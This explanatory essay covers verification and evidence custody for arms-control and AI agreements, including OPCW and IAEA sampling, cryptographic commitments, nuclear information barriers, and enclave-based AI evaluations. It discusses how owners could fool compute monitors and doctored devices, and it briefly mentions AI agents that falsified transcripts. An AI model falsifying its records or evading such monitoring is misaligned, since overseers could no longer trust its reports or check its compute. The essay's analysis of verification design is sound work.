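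The next step is to split the sample. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes eight portions: one for the host, two for inspectors to use on site, and five for outside laboratories. The host can test its own portion to protect itself against a wrong result from the inspectors. If they reported sarin and the host found none, it could ask for a test of a sealed spare.

The OPCW's laboratory sends out the portions of each sample under codes, which makes it harder for analysts to favour their government's version of events, although in a famous case they can probably guess where the sample came from. The treaty requires analysis in at least two designated laboratories, which must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests or lose the work, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. A second laboratory can expose a mistake or a dishonest analyst in the first, but not contamination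 that occurred before the sample was split, because both laboratories would correctly find the contaminant.

Laboratories also receive material whose contents the OPCW already knows. A presentation published by AFAD, Turkey's disaster agency, describes the set used in proficiency tests. It includes the sample, a blank (for example, similar soil with nothing added) and a control to which the organisers have added known chemicals. If a laboratory reports nerve agent in the blank, something in its process is contaminated and its positive results are weak evidence. Missing a chemical in the control casts the same doubt on its negative results. In the earlier model, blanks help keep the false-alarm probability f low and controls help keep the detection probability d high.

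Samples can degrade in storage. The OPCW's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) estimates that, at worst, the original chemical could disappear within weeks or months. Chemists can usually still identify it from its breakdown products. Traces are more of a problem because they can stick to the container's walls, and a later test may then find nothing. The advisers recommended analysing wipes within a month and storing soil at −18 °C and urine or plasma at −80 °C. At the time, the OPCW stored its samples at room temperature or 4 °C. A host could honestly test its own portion years later and get a different result from the OPCW, so the custody record needs to include storage temperatures as well as signatures.

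Strict rules can prevent inspectors from reaching a conclusion that is probably true. In Syria, the government gave the UN mission five blood samples, which it said doctors had drawn from soldiers after an alleged attack at Ashrafiah Sahnaya on 25 August 2013. DNA tests matched the blood to the soldiers, and all five samples tested positive for sarin exposure. Samples that the mission drew itself a month later were negative. The DNA showed whose blood it was, but not when or where the soldiers had met the sarin. The mission concluded that the evidence suggested a small attack, but that it could not link the survivors to the alleged event and site. (Its conclusions date the government's samples to 24 August, the day before the attack. This looks like a slip copied from the passage on another incident, and it is just the sort of slip that custody records are meant to catch.)

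No party to the conflict denied that someone had used chemical weapons at Khan al-Asal. The mission still said it could not independently verify their release there, partly because it had no samples collected under a chain of custody.

### The Salisbury control sample

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer convicted of spying, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that it said the Soviet Union had developed. It blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to identify the chemical independently.

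The OPCW's team arrived on 21 March. It collected environmental samples and took blood from the Skripals and a police officer, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). The sealed samples reached the OPCW's laboratory on 23 March. Staff split them in front of a British expert, who received a portion of each. Two designated laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. The team also obtained portions of samples the British had taken earlier, to check Britain's analysis.

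The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published on 12 April, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical without naming it. The full report, which went to all member states, named the chemical.

Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland had also found BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and its precursors (ingredients for making it) in the samples, according to the translation in The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. He said that NATO countries had possessed BZ and that the Soviet Union had never developed it. According to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*, he also asked why the OPCW had left the Swiss conclusions out of its report. If Lavrov was right, the OPCW had suppressed evidence that pointed away from Russia.

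The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, answered on 18 April in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (OPCW, 2018). He said the OPCW's laboratory had put a BZ precursor known as 3Q into the control sample. Two designated laboratories had correctly reported finding it, and the full report included their finding. Üzümcü said that 3Q had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Speaking for Britain, Wilson (2018) added in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* that none of the four laboratories had detected BZ in any sample collected there.

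The OPCW's explanation is much more convincing than Lavrov's. The UN mission in Syria had listed the OPCW's instructions for preparing control samples five years earlier, so the OPCW did not invent the practice for this case. Lavrov was also wrong about the history. The Trench points out that the Soviet Union or Russia had a variant of BZ called Substance 78.

But member states had to rely on the OPCW's account of what it had put into the control sample. The OPCW does not give them the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work. Spiez's contract also forbade it to confirm or deny anything. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that Russia's foreign ministry had told the OPCW to end "this cat-and-mouse game" and release all its data. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Shulgin (2018) said Russia would accept no conclusions until its experts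 had access to the victims and to the underlying analyses.

The OPCW could have prepared for this by recording the control's contents before sending it out and leaving sealed copies of the record with several member states, including Russia. Those states could have opened the copies in April and compared them with the laboratories' results. Russia might well have rejected the findings anyway, but undecided governments would have had something to check. The OPCW's advisers had probably encouraged complacency in 2016, when they wrote that its procedures protected the analysis "from any suggestion of tampering".

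The OPCW's chain of custody also began 17 days after the poisoning, so it could not show who had been at the site before then. Blood samples taken directly from the victims, after their identity documents were checked, were harder to plant than contamination on a door handle. None of this identified the poisoner. Wilson accepted that neither the British nor the OPCW analysis revealed the country or laboratory of origin, and Shulgin made much the same point about the OPCW's report. Britain's case against Russia depended on intelligence, past conduct and motive.

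### Sampling at Parchin

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had much less control over its samples in 2015 at Parchin, an Iranian military complex. It had information that in 2000 Iran had installed a large cylinder in a building there, and that the cylinder was suitable for explosive tests of nuclear weapon components. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. Diplomats said Iran would allow an investigation only if Iranian staff took the samples, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015).

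The IAEA agreed to let Iran take the samples at Parchin and then had to defend the arrangement. Tero Varjoranta, its deputy head, said that inspected countries had taken their own samples on more than 40 occasions. At Parchin, the agency had agreed the sampling points, followed the work with video, still cameras and GPS, and had peers review the process. Amano, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, said that the Iranians' only role had been to swipe the surfaces and that the agency could confirm the samples were authentic. Its own experts would analyse them in Vienna.

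Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, objected that he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had collected the environmental samples itself. According to Israel National News, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told an Iranian news agency that no IAEA inspector had been allowed in to take samples "or supervise our sampling". His account and Amano's may differ mainly over what counts as supervision. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* describes sampling that inspectors directed without being physically present.

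Host staff also take the samples in most chemical inspections, but it was unusual for the inspectors to be absent. Cameras and GPS can show that somebody swiped the agreed wall, but an inspector in the room could also have noticed something unexpected and asked for another swipe. Amano and Varjoranta entered the building only after the sampling, and saw signs of recent renovation.

The IAEA (2015) found none of the explosive compounds or precursors that it would have expected from long-term storage of such chemicals. New satellite images supported the earlier evidence of a large cylinder at the site. The agency concluded that its information did not support Iran's account of the building. It also found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, but considered this too few to show a connection with nuclear material.

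The Iranians could have supported their story by adding traces of explosives to the samples. The absence of such traces is some evidence that they did not doctor the samples, although they could still have avoided or removed other traces. The IAEA's larger problem was what had happened before anyone took a sample. After it first asked for access in February 2012, satellite images showed workers covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. The agency said that this had "seriously undermined" its ability to carry out verification. Even perfect custody of the samples could not have recovered any evidence that this work removed.

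The uranium also remained unexplained. According to a summary of *Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran’s Past Nuclear Arms Work* (Solomon, 2016), the Obama administration found the particles consistent with past weapons work at the site but still believed that Iran had stopped such work in 2003. Heinonen (2016) asked in *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* where the material had come from. More samples might have answered that, but Iranian officials had said there would be no second visit.

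### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

Custody must also keep evidence from people who should not have it. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and continued to pay them. It also relied on governments for intelligence and equipment. In the later 1990s, it listened to Iraqi security communications to find out how Iraq was hiding things.

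In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used this work to gather intelligence for itself. In March The Washington Post reported that US agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system without telling the commission. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied knowingly helping any country with its own spying. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back.

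The reports gave Iraq a plausible excuse for refusing access, though they did not show that UNSCOM's findings about weapons were false. If a guard turned inspectors away from a presidential building, other governments could not easily tell whether Iraq was hiding weapons or protecting its leader from people who might pass on the floor plan.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, its head, insisted that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence about where to look but could not expect the inspectors' raw information in return.

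This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though a UN contract cannot stop an inspector from talking to a former employer. It also gave governments less reason to share what they knew, because they got nothing in return. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the invasion of March 2003, too short to find out whether the new rules would have won Iraq's trust.

### Fingerprints of logs

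Inspectors now collect far more files than samples. In January 2026, the OPCW team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria reported reviewing over 15,600 files and data on 13 samples (OPCW, 2026). A file is easy to alter without a visible mark, but there is a good mathematical way to seal one.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. One common function, SHA-256, always produces a hash of 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but if a full stop is added to the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25. A computer can calculate a hash almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

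Suppose a company's log for February reads "Hall 3: 412,000 chip-hours". On 1 March the company gives an inspector the log's fingerprint but keeps the log itself. In September the inspector asks to see the log. If the company changes the figure to 300,000, the new version's fingerprint will not match the one the inspector holds, so the company has to produce the original or fail the check.

An inspector may be able to work out a log from its hash alone. If the inspector knows the log's wording and that its figure is a whole number of thousands below a million, there are only 1,000 possible logs, and the inspector can hash them all on a laptop to find the match. The company therefore adds a long random number to the log before hashing it, and reveals both the log and the random number when challenged. The resulting hash is called a commitment. It hides the log until the company reveals it,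 and prevents the company from substituting a different log.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, proposes a larger scheme based on this for an agreement between rival states. Devices attached to a data centre's network cables would record what its AI chips were doing. The inspecting side would receive only signed hashes of the records, while the owner kept the readable versions on the premises. Inspectors would later pick records at random, and the owner would have to enter them into a secure system for checking.

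Random sampling can work well even when violations are rare. Suppose a company has committed to 10,000 logs, 50 of which record forbidden work. By the sampling formula in the previous section, inspectors who open 200 logs at random have about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 50, and those who open 600 have over a 95% chance. The inspectors must choose the logs after the company has committed, because a company that knew the choice in advance could write innocent versions of those logs and commit to them instead.

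#### True, complete or merely unchanged

A matching fingerprint proves only that the log has not changed since the day of commitment, not that it was accurate then. If Hall 3 ran for 900,000 chip-hours and somebody typed 412,000 before the log was committed, the false log will still match its fingerprint. The same would be true of the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified.

A fingerprint does not prove that the set of logs is complete, since a log that nobody wrote has no fingerprint. An agreement can require the company to submit a fingerprint for each hall every hour, so that inspectors notice a gap, but the company could still submit the fingerprint of a log that describes a busy hall as idle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared work from making sure there is no undeclared work. Fingerprints mostly help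 with the first. For the second, inspectors need evidence from outside the company's own records, such as power measurements, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

Cankaya's devices would make logs harder to falsify, because the record comes from the cable and not from an employee. But the inspectors must then trust the devices, which a state might replace or tamper with. Cankaya proposes using several simple devices from different supply chains to compute the same hashes, and physically guarding the devices. The design is still a working draft. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around such devices until substantial further research and construction is done.

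A mismatch is also ambiguous, because a cosmic ray can flip a single bit in a stored file and change the fingerprint as thoroughly as a forgery would. Cankaya points out that cheats can pass off violations as faults if inspectors excuse every fault, but an agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. The parties therefore need to test the equipment for typical errors and agree beforehand on how much more the owner must disclose after a mismatch. They also need a rule that penalizes the loss of logs, because a company would otherwise lose the incriminating ones deliberately.

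### Notes, copies and keys

Custody continues after the panel has finished. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, from the UN's disarmament office, tells investigators to maintain custody until they destroy the samples. In August 2007, staff who were closing UNMOVIC's office in New York found containers from an Iraqi chemical weapons site. The inventory suggested that one, which had been there for about eleven years, held phosgene, a poison gas. Tests later found a harmless solvent. The inspectorate had misidentified the contents and kept the container in an office where it did not belong.

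Someone has to hold the panel's notes, copies of the evidence and encryption keys. If the panel keeps readable copies, one successful break-in can expose everything the inspected party was trying to protect. On 13 April 2018, the day after the OPCW published its Salisbury summary, Dutch security services caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to get into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to its headquarters. The Dutch government said they had planned to go on to the laboratory in Spiez. Russia denied that they were spying.

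The readable logs are safer with their owner, with only commitments (cryptographic fingerprints of the logs) stored elsewhere, because a thief learns almost nothing from properly made commitments. The owner may destroy the logs, so the agreement needs to fix how long it must keep them and treat early deletion as a failed check. Each rival government should also hold a copy of the fingerprints, because a sole keeper that changed sides could replace a fingerprint with one that matches a forged log.

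The panel's notes cannot stay with the inspected party, because it would learn what the members suspected and which protected methods they had used. The panel could encrypt the notes and split the key among three keepers. In a simplified example, the key is 5 and the panel draws the line y = 5 + 3x. The keepers each get one point on the line: (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14). Any two keepers can draw the line through their points and read the key where it crosses the vertical axis. One keeper alone cannot find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

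If two rival governments and a neutral institution hold the shares of a key split like this, a breach at one keeper would not expose the notes, and losing one share would not make them permanently unreadable. If the neutral institution changed its allegiance, it would still need one government's share to read the notes. The other two keepers could re-encrypt the notes with a new key and destroy the old encrypted copies, but this works only if the disloyal keeper has not already copied them. Any two keepers who collude can read everything, so choosing the keepers matters about as much as choosing the panel members.

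A key cannot protect what members remember or what they copied while the file was open. A member may later work for a rival company or come to believe that the public ought to know, as when internal OPCW documents leaked during the dispute over its report on an attack in Douma, Syria. A government that stores an archive can also change its policy. The United States, which holds the Northern Ireland commission's inventory, has changed administrations several times since 2011.

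The hash functions used to seal logs can also become insecure. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, a function that was once widely used. A company that could do this with its logs could commit to one version and later produce the other. Keepers of old commitments therefore need to have the logs hashed again with a newer function before the old one is broken. After that, a matching hash will no longer prove that a log is the original.

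## Instruments that release only an agreed answer

An information barrier shows only an answer, such as pass or fail, and hides the secret measurement behind it. Panel members can rely on the result without seeing the measurement, so they cannot leak it. They do need to trust the device, but that is easier to arrange than access to the measurement, because a rival's engineers can study an unclassified design without a security clearance.

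### A green light for plutonium

Weapons laboratories developed these instruments for nuclear disarmament. Suppose a state declares that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. Inspectors could check this by measuring the radiation, but any useful radiation measurement of a classified object is itself classified, as *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* explains. The instrument therefore compares the measurement with an unclassified threshold and shows inspectors only the result, which is unclassified.

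With invented numbers, a measurement could go like this:

1. The owner's staff place the container in front of two detectors, with the electronics sealed away from the inspectors.
2. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays. Each form (isotope) of plutonium emits its own set of energies, and the computer calculates that plutonium-240 makes up 6% of the plutonium.
3. The other detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, and the rate of these bursts implies 120 grams of plutonium-240.
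4. The computer divides 120 grams by 0.06 and gets 2 kilograms of plutonium in total.
5. It compares the results with the agreed limits, say at most 7% plutonium-240 and at least 500 grams in total. Both results pass, so a green light comes on.
6. The computer deletes the readings.

The inspectors learn that the container holds at least 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium, but not the 6% or 2-kilogram figures, which could help someone work out the warhead's design.

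The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this method in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from weapons programmes without learning weapons secrets. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that inspectors would check the presence of plutonium, its isotopes and its mass. Most of the equipment resembled what the agency already used in ordinary inspections, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. By late 2001 the work was moving from testing concepts to building systems for particular sites, as Shea reported in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). Political support then faded, and the initiative ended before the agency had inspected any classified plutonium this way.

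At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed a Russian delegation a system with an information barrier measuring a real weapon component. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in an open mode that showed the readings, then switched to a secure mode and measured the weapon component. Afterwards the Russians chose one of the two samples to be measured again in secure mode, to check whether the lights agreed with the earlier readings. The system also shut down when someone tried to breach the barrier. In 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended, Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype of the system planned for it.

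The second measurement at Los Alamos served as a control and gave good evidence that the system worked properly on a known sample. But a dishonest builder could have programmed the system to behave differently when it detected the weapon component, and no test on other samples would have revealed this.

### Leaks and dishonest lights

The warhead's owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing. A device built by the inspectors might store the readings in spare memory or send them out by radio. The inspectors have to be able to trust the light, because a device built by the owner might show green for a box of scrap metal.

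Measures that reassure one side often worry the other. The inspectors want to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then it might contain a classified reading. The owner wants to keep the device in its own building, where the inspectors cannot see what happens to it overnight.

Joint design solves part of this problem. If engineers from both sides agree on every component and line of code, and leave out everything the measurement does not need, there are fewer places to hide a trick. Both sides can then inspect the finished device before it goes near a warhead. But the owner could still swap a part between the inspection and the measurement.

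Random selection among duplicate devices makes such a swap risky. Suppose the owner supplies ten devices that should be identical. The inspectors pick one at random to use on the warhead and take the other nine home to dismantle. The owner keeps the used device, so no classified reading leaves the site. If the owner has doctored one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use that one on the warhead and find nothing wrong with the other nine. If the owner has doctored two, the inspectors are certain to take at least one of them home.

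Dismantling only three of the nine works almost as well. The owner's best plan is then to doctor two devices. The chance that the inspectors use one of these and miss the other is 2/10 × 6/9, or about 13%.

These figures hold only if the inspectors can recognise a doctored device when they open it. If they cannot, all ten devices could be doctored in the same way. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of added atoms in the silicon. They added no circuitry, and the change would have been very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

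### The British and Norwegian exercises

Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire them. The two countries nevertheless began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a battery-powered unit that is made of ordinary commercial components and connects to a gamma-ray detector. Each country built a prototype from the joint design.

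Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the owner to replace any module and then check the one removed. After a measurement, they could examine every module except the data processor, an awkward exception because the processor controls which light comes on.

The countries tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009. In the exercise, Norway played Torland, a fictional country dismantling a bomb, and Britain played Luvania, whose inspectors watched. These roles let each side see the other's difficulties and reduced the risk of revealing real weapons information. Radioactive cobalt replaced plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the cobalt moved between containers, and the barrier confirmed the material each time.

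By the end, the inspectors were highly confident that the declared object had gone through the whole process. But Torland had supplied all the equipment used inside its facility, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. The inspectors also had no way to confirm that the object was the declared type of bomb, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialisation problem". A state could present a lump of weapons-grade plutonium as a warhead, receive a green light at every stage and keep the real warhead elsewhere.

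In December 2010 the countries held another exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Norway as the inspector, and it went less well. For security reasons, the hosts would not discuss how the containers were made and did not provide building plans. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fool the detector, so they never developed a suitable plan for using it.

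*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that engineers used the barrier to measure real plutonium, in samples of some hundreds of grams, at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They then made its analysis more accurate and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards. These tests let them evaluate how often the barrier gives a wrong green or red light in a laboratory, but they were still working out how to interpret a light when the object is unknown and the measurement takes place in the field.

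### Testing a model inside a locked computer

An AI company's logs could go through a similar barrier. To check the compute ceiling of 10²⁶ operations, an agreed program could calculate training compute from the parameters and tokens in the company's log and return only "below" or "above". The inspector would learn neither number. (A commitment could show that the company had not changed the log since an earlier date.)

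One way to build such an instrument is with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. Each party compares this fingerprint with the one it expects before sending any secrets, a check called attestation.

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its secret tests. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data, and both organisations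 reviewed and approved the code. The enclave then ran GPT-2 on the five rows, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The set-up hid the model's weights and the test data from the other side, but not the model's architecture. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

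The pilot was a fair test of the procedure, but no real secrets were at risk. OpenMined later accepted this, writing in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot "did not accomplish the central milestone" of protecting confidential assets on both sides.

#### The first test with real secrets

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets, described in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with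 its own questions about content harmful in Singapore.

In the evaluation described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), Google kept the model's weights and part of its code private, while the evaluators did the same with their questions and the model's answers. The paper explains the method but gives no scores.

Hidden code is a problem for this method because each side normally has to read a program before trusting it with secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting a party hide a section of code if that section calls only functions from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not sending data over a network. The evaluators could then be fairly sure that the hidden code cannot send out their questions, even without knowing what it does.

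The pilot did not fully achieve this. Google's software used private functions that the project had no time to replace, so some of the code could not be inspected and was not restricted by the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code, because the build uses Google's private signing keys.

A larger weakness for a suspicious government is that Google owned the model, supplied the computers and ran the service that signed and checked the attestation. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chipmaker do not conspire against them, and here the cloud company was also the inspected party. This arrangement may be acceptable to an evaluator that mainly wants to keep its questions out of training data, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty.

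The model was also small enough to run on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips for the weights alone. In January Brundage and colleagues had written that confidential testing would have to become significantly more efficient to be practical for frontier models. The enclave itself slows a chip by less than 5%, but engineers still have to connect many enclaves and make sure the timing of messages between them reveals nothing about the model.

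### Data centres that both sides inspect

Rival states may not trust any enclave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. They also discuss a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, where inspectors could rerun part of a company's declared work. If the results match the company's records, and the declared work accounts for nearly all the time on its chips, the company had little computing time left for a secret training run.

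Both sides would need to inspect the building and its equipment, then guard them together. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" of this kind and list them among the things engineers still have to build. A small cluster could be enough, because inspectors would rerun only a sample of the work. But the company would have to send its models and data to a building its rivals had helped fit out, which it might find harder to accept than an enclave.

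### From network cable to disclosure

Cankaya's draft tries to avoid the need for any computer chip that both sides trust. It follows a single chatbot request through the system. (The previous section describes the draft's use of fingerprints.)

The request enters a group of AI chips through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A device on the cable, called a tap, fingerprints the traffic in small batches without interpreting it. The tap sends no timestamps, because someone could hide information in their last digits. Both sides record when each fingerprint arrives.

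The owner has to be sure that the tap sends nothing but the fingerprints. A simple glass splitter copies the tap's output, so the owner receives the same data as the inspecting side and can check it by recalculating the fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic. The tap's laser pulses might still carry a hidden message in their shape or timing, so the owner's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back before it leaves the building. Another splitter lets the tap check that the owner has not changed the fingerprints on the way.

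Later the inspecting side chooses some fingerprints at random and sends its choice over a one-way link. The owner must then send the matching data into an isolated room in the data centre. The room contains at least three computer systems made from different parts. The owner trusts one, the inspecting side trusts another and a third party trusts the third. Each system checks the data against the fingerprints and then repeats the original computation.

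The repetition has to be exact. AI chips round off numbers as they add them, so the same additions in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The owner therefore has to supply details such as the software version and how many requests the chips handled at once. A fast chip that repeats the work receives the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot copy it.

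Software then checks whether the work broke a rule, for example by using an unapproved model. The three systems compare verdicts, and a message leaves the room only if they agree. If they find no violation, the message can contain only the fingerprints that the inspecting side chose. If they find one, the message can identify the fingerprints of the suspicious data.

If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the three systems disagree, people have to investigate. A dishonest inspecting side could exploit this by making its own system disagree on purpose, since each false disagreement can reveal one bit of information. Ten could in principle distinguish 1,024 possible values of a secret number. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

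Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace the isolated room. They let a company prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. But they are slow to produce. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. This could be tolerable for small samples, but not for checking everything a data centre does.

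### What exists so far

The parts of Cankaya's proposed system are at very different stages of development. Stock exchanges already use network taps, and Cankaya has exactly reproduced the computations of one small model. But nobody has built the complete system, and nobody knows how well it would work against a state trying to cheat.

| Instrument | Demonstrated | Still to come |
| --- | --- | --- |
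| American and Russian warhead barriers | Measurement of a weapon component at Los Alamos in 2000; a Russian prototype in 2009 | Use in an inspection under an agreement |
| British and Norwegian barrier | Field exercise with cobalt in 2009; laboratory tests with plutonium in 2012 and 2014 | A mass measurement; reliable use on unknown objects in the field |
| Secure enclaves for AI tests | Procedure with public stand-ins in 2024; a small commercial model and secret questions in 2026 | Large models on many chips; protection that rival states would accept |
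| Low-trust compute system | Some separate parts, such as commercial taps and exact repetition for one small model | The complete system, and serious attempts to defeat it |
| Jointly inspected data centre for rerunning AI work | Nothing yet | Construction, joint guarding and a trial |

### Decisions that remain with experts

Someone has to choose a test that measures the right thing. A green light for plutonium does not prove that an object is a warhead, and a training run below 10²⁶ operations can still produce a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about AI rules in general, and leave whether a technical limit serves its purpose to a separate analysis. Even in the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and evaluated the answers, and the enclave did not determine whether the model was safe.

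Experts also have to set the threshold. In the earlier example, the genuine container holds 2 kilograms of plutonium, and a cheat might use a fake with 1.5 kilograms. The measured mass varies around the true mass with a standard deviation of 0.15 kilograms. If the threshold is 1.75 kilograms, about 5% of genuine containers fail (the false-alarm probability f) and about 95% of fakes fail (the detection probability d). Lowering the threshold to 1.6 kilograms reduces f to about 0.4%, but it also reduces d to about 75%.

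The owner has reason to prefer the lower threshold, which reduces false accusations and reveals less about the warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom found that inspectors cannot set a mass threshold unless the owner gives some indication of the mass. The experts who negotiate the threshold therefore need to understand the weapon, the detector and the ways to cheat, so at least some of them will probably have to come from the weapons laboratories.

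A red light could mean that the owner cheated, that a detector failed or that someone placed the container badly, and the barrier deletes the readings that an engineer would normally use to find the cause. In AI, the number of alarms could also be a problem. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At three million a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce about three false alarms daily, and experts would have to tell them apart from real violations. Suspicion can spread quickly in such cases. An American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed that confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

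Experts from both sides must approve the equipment before anyone uses it. The owner's engineers check whether it could leak secrets, and the inspectors' engineers check whether its light could show a false result. They have to repeat at least part of this work after every repair or software update. A compromised engineer could still approve a doctored device, so q, the probability the relying party assigns to an unfaithful report, stays above zero. But each government can send engineers it trusts, and they can examine the device before it holds any secrets.

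## Confidence words, thresholds and ranges

A panel that cannot publish its evidence has to decide how precisely to describe what the evidence shows. Suppose it has checked whether a company kept its training runs under a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. It could give a verdict, such as "the company complied", or add a probability word, as in "the company very likely complied". It could report a threshold result, as a pass-or-fail instrument would, such as "the largest run was below 10²⁶ operations". Or it could publish a range, such as "the largest run used between 7 and 8 × 10²⁵ operations".

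A relying party learns most from the range, because it shows how much room the company had left under the ceiling, but the company's competitors also learn most from it. The verdict discloses very little, but it also hides judgements that readers might dispute, such as whether two runs that shared a starting model should count as one.

### Words for probabilities

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office responsible, had odds of about 65/35 in mind. His colleagues had all agreed to the sentence, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

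US intelligence agencies now have a fixed scale, which the Director of National Intelligence set out in a 2015 directive on analytic standards.

| Term | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Other bodies use the same words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" to mean a probability of 66% to 100%. A panel whose readers come from several countries and professions should therefore print the number next to the word.

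In the earlier example, the chance of a violation after a finding of compliance was 2.6%, 6.8% or 12.4%, depending on how far a government trusted the panel. On the American scale, the first is "almost no chance" and the other two are "very unlikely". If three governments with these estimates each leave the agreement once the chance exceeds 5%, the wording is enough to tell which one stays and which two leave. If the limit is 10%, it isn't enough, because "very unlikely" covers both the government at 6.8%, which stays, and the one at 12.4%, which leaves.

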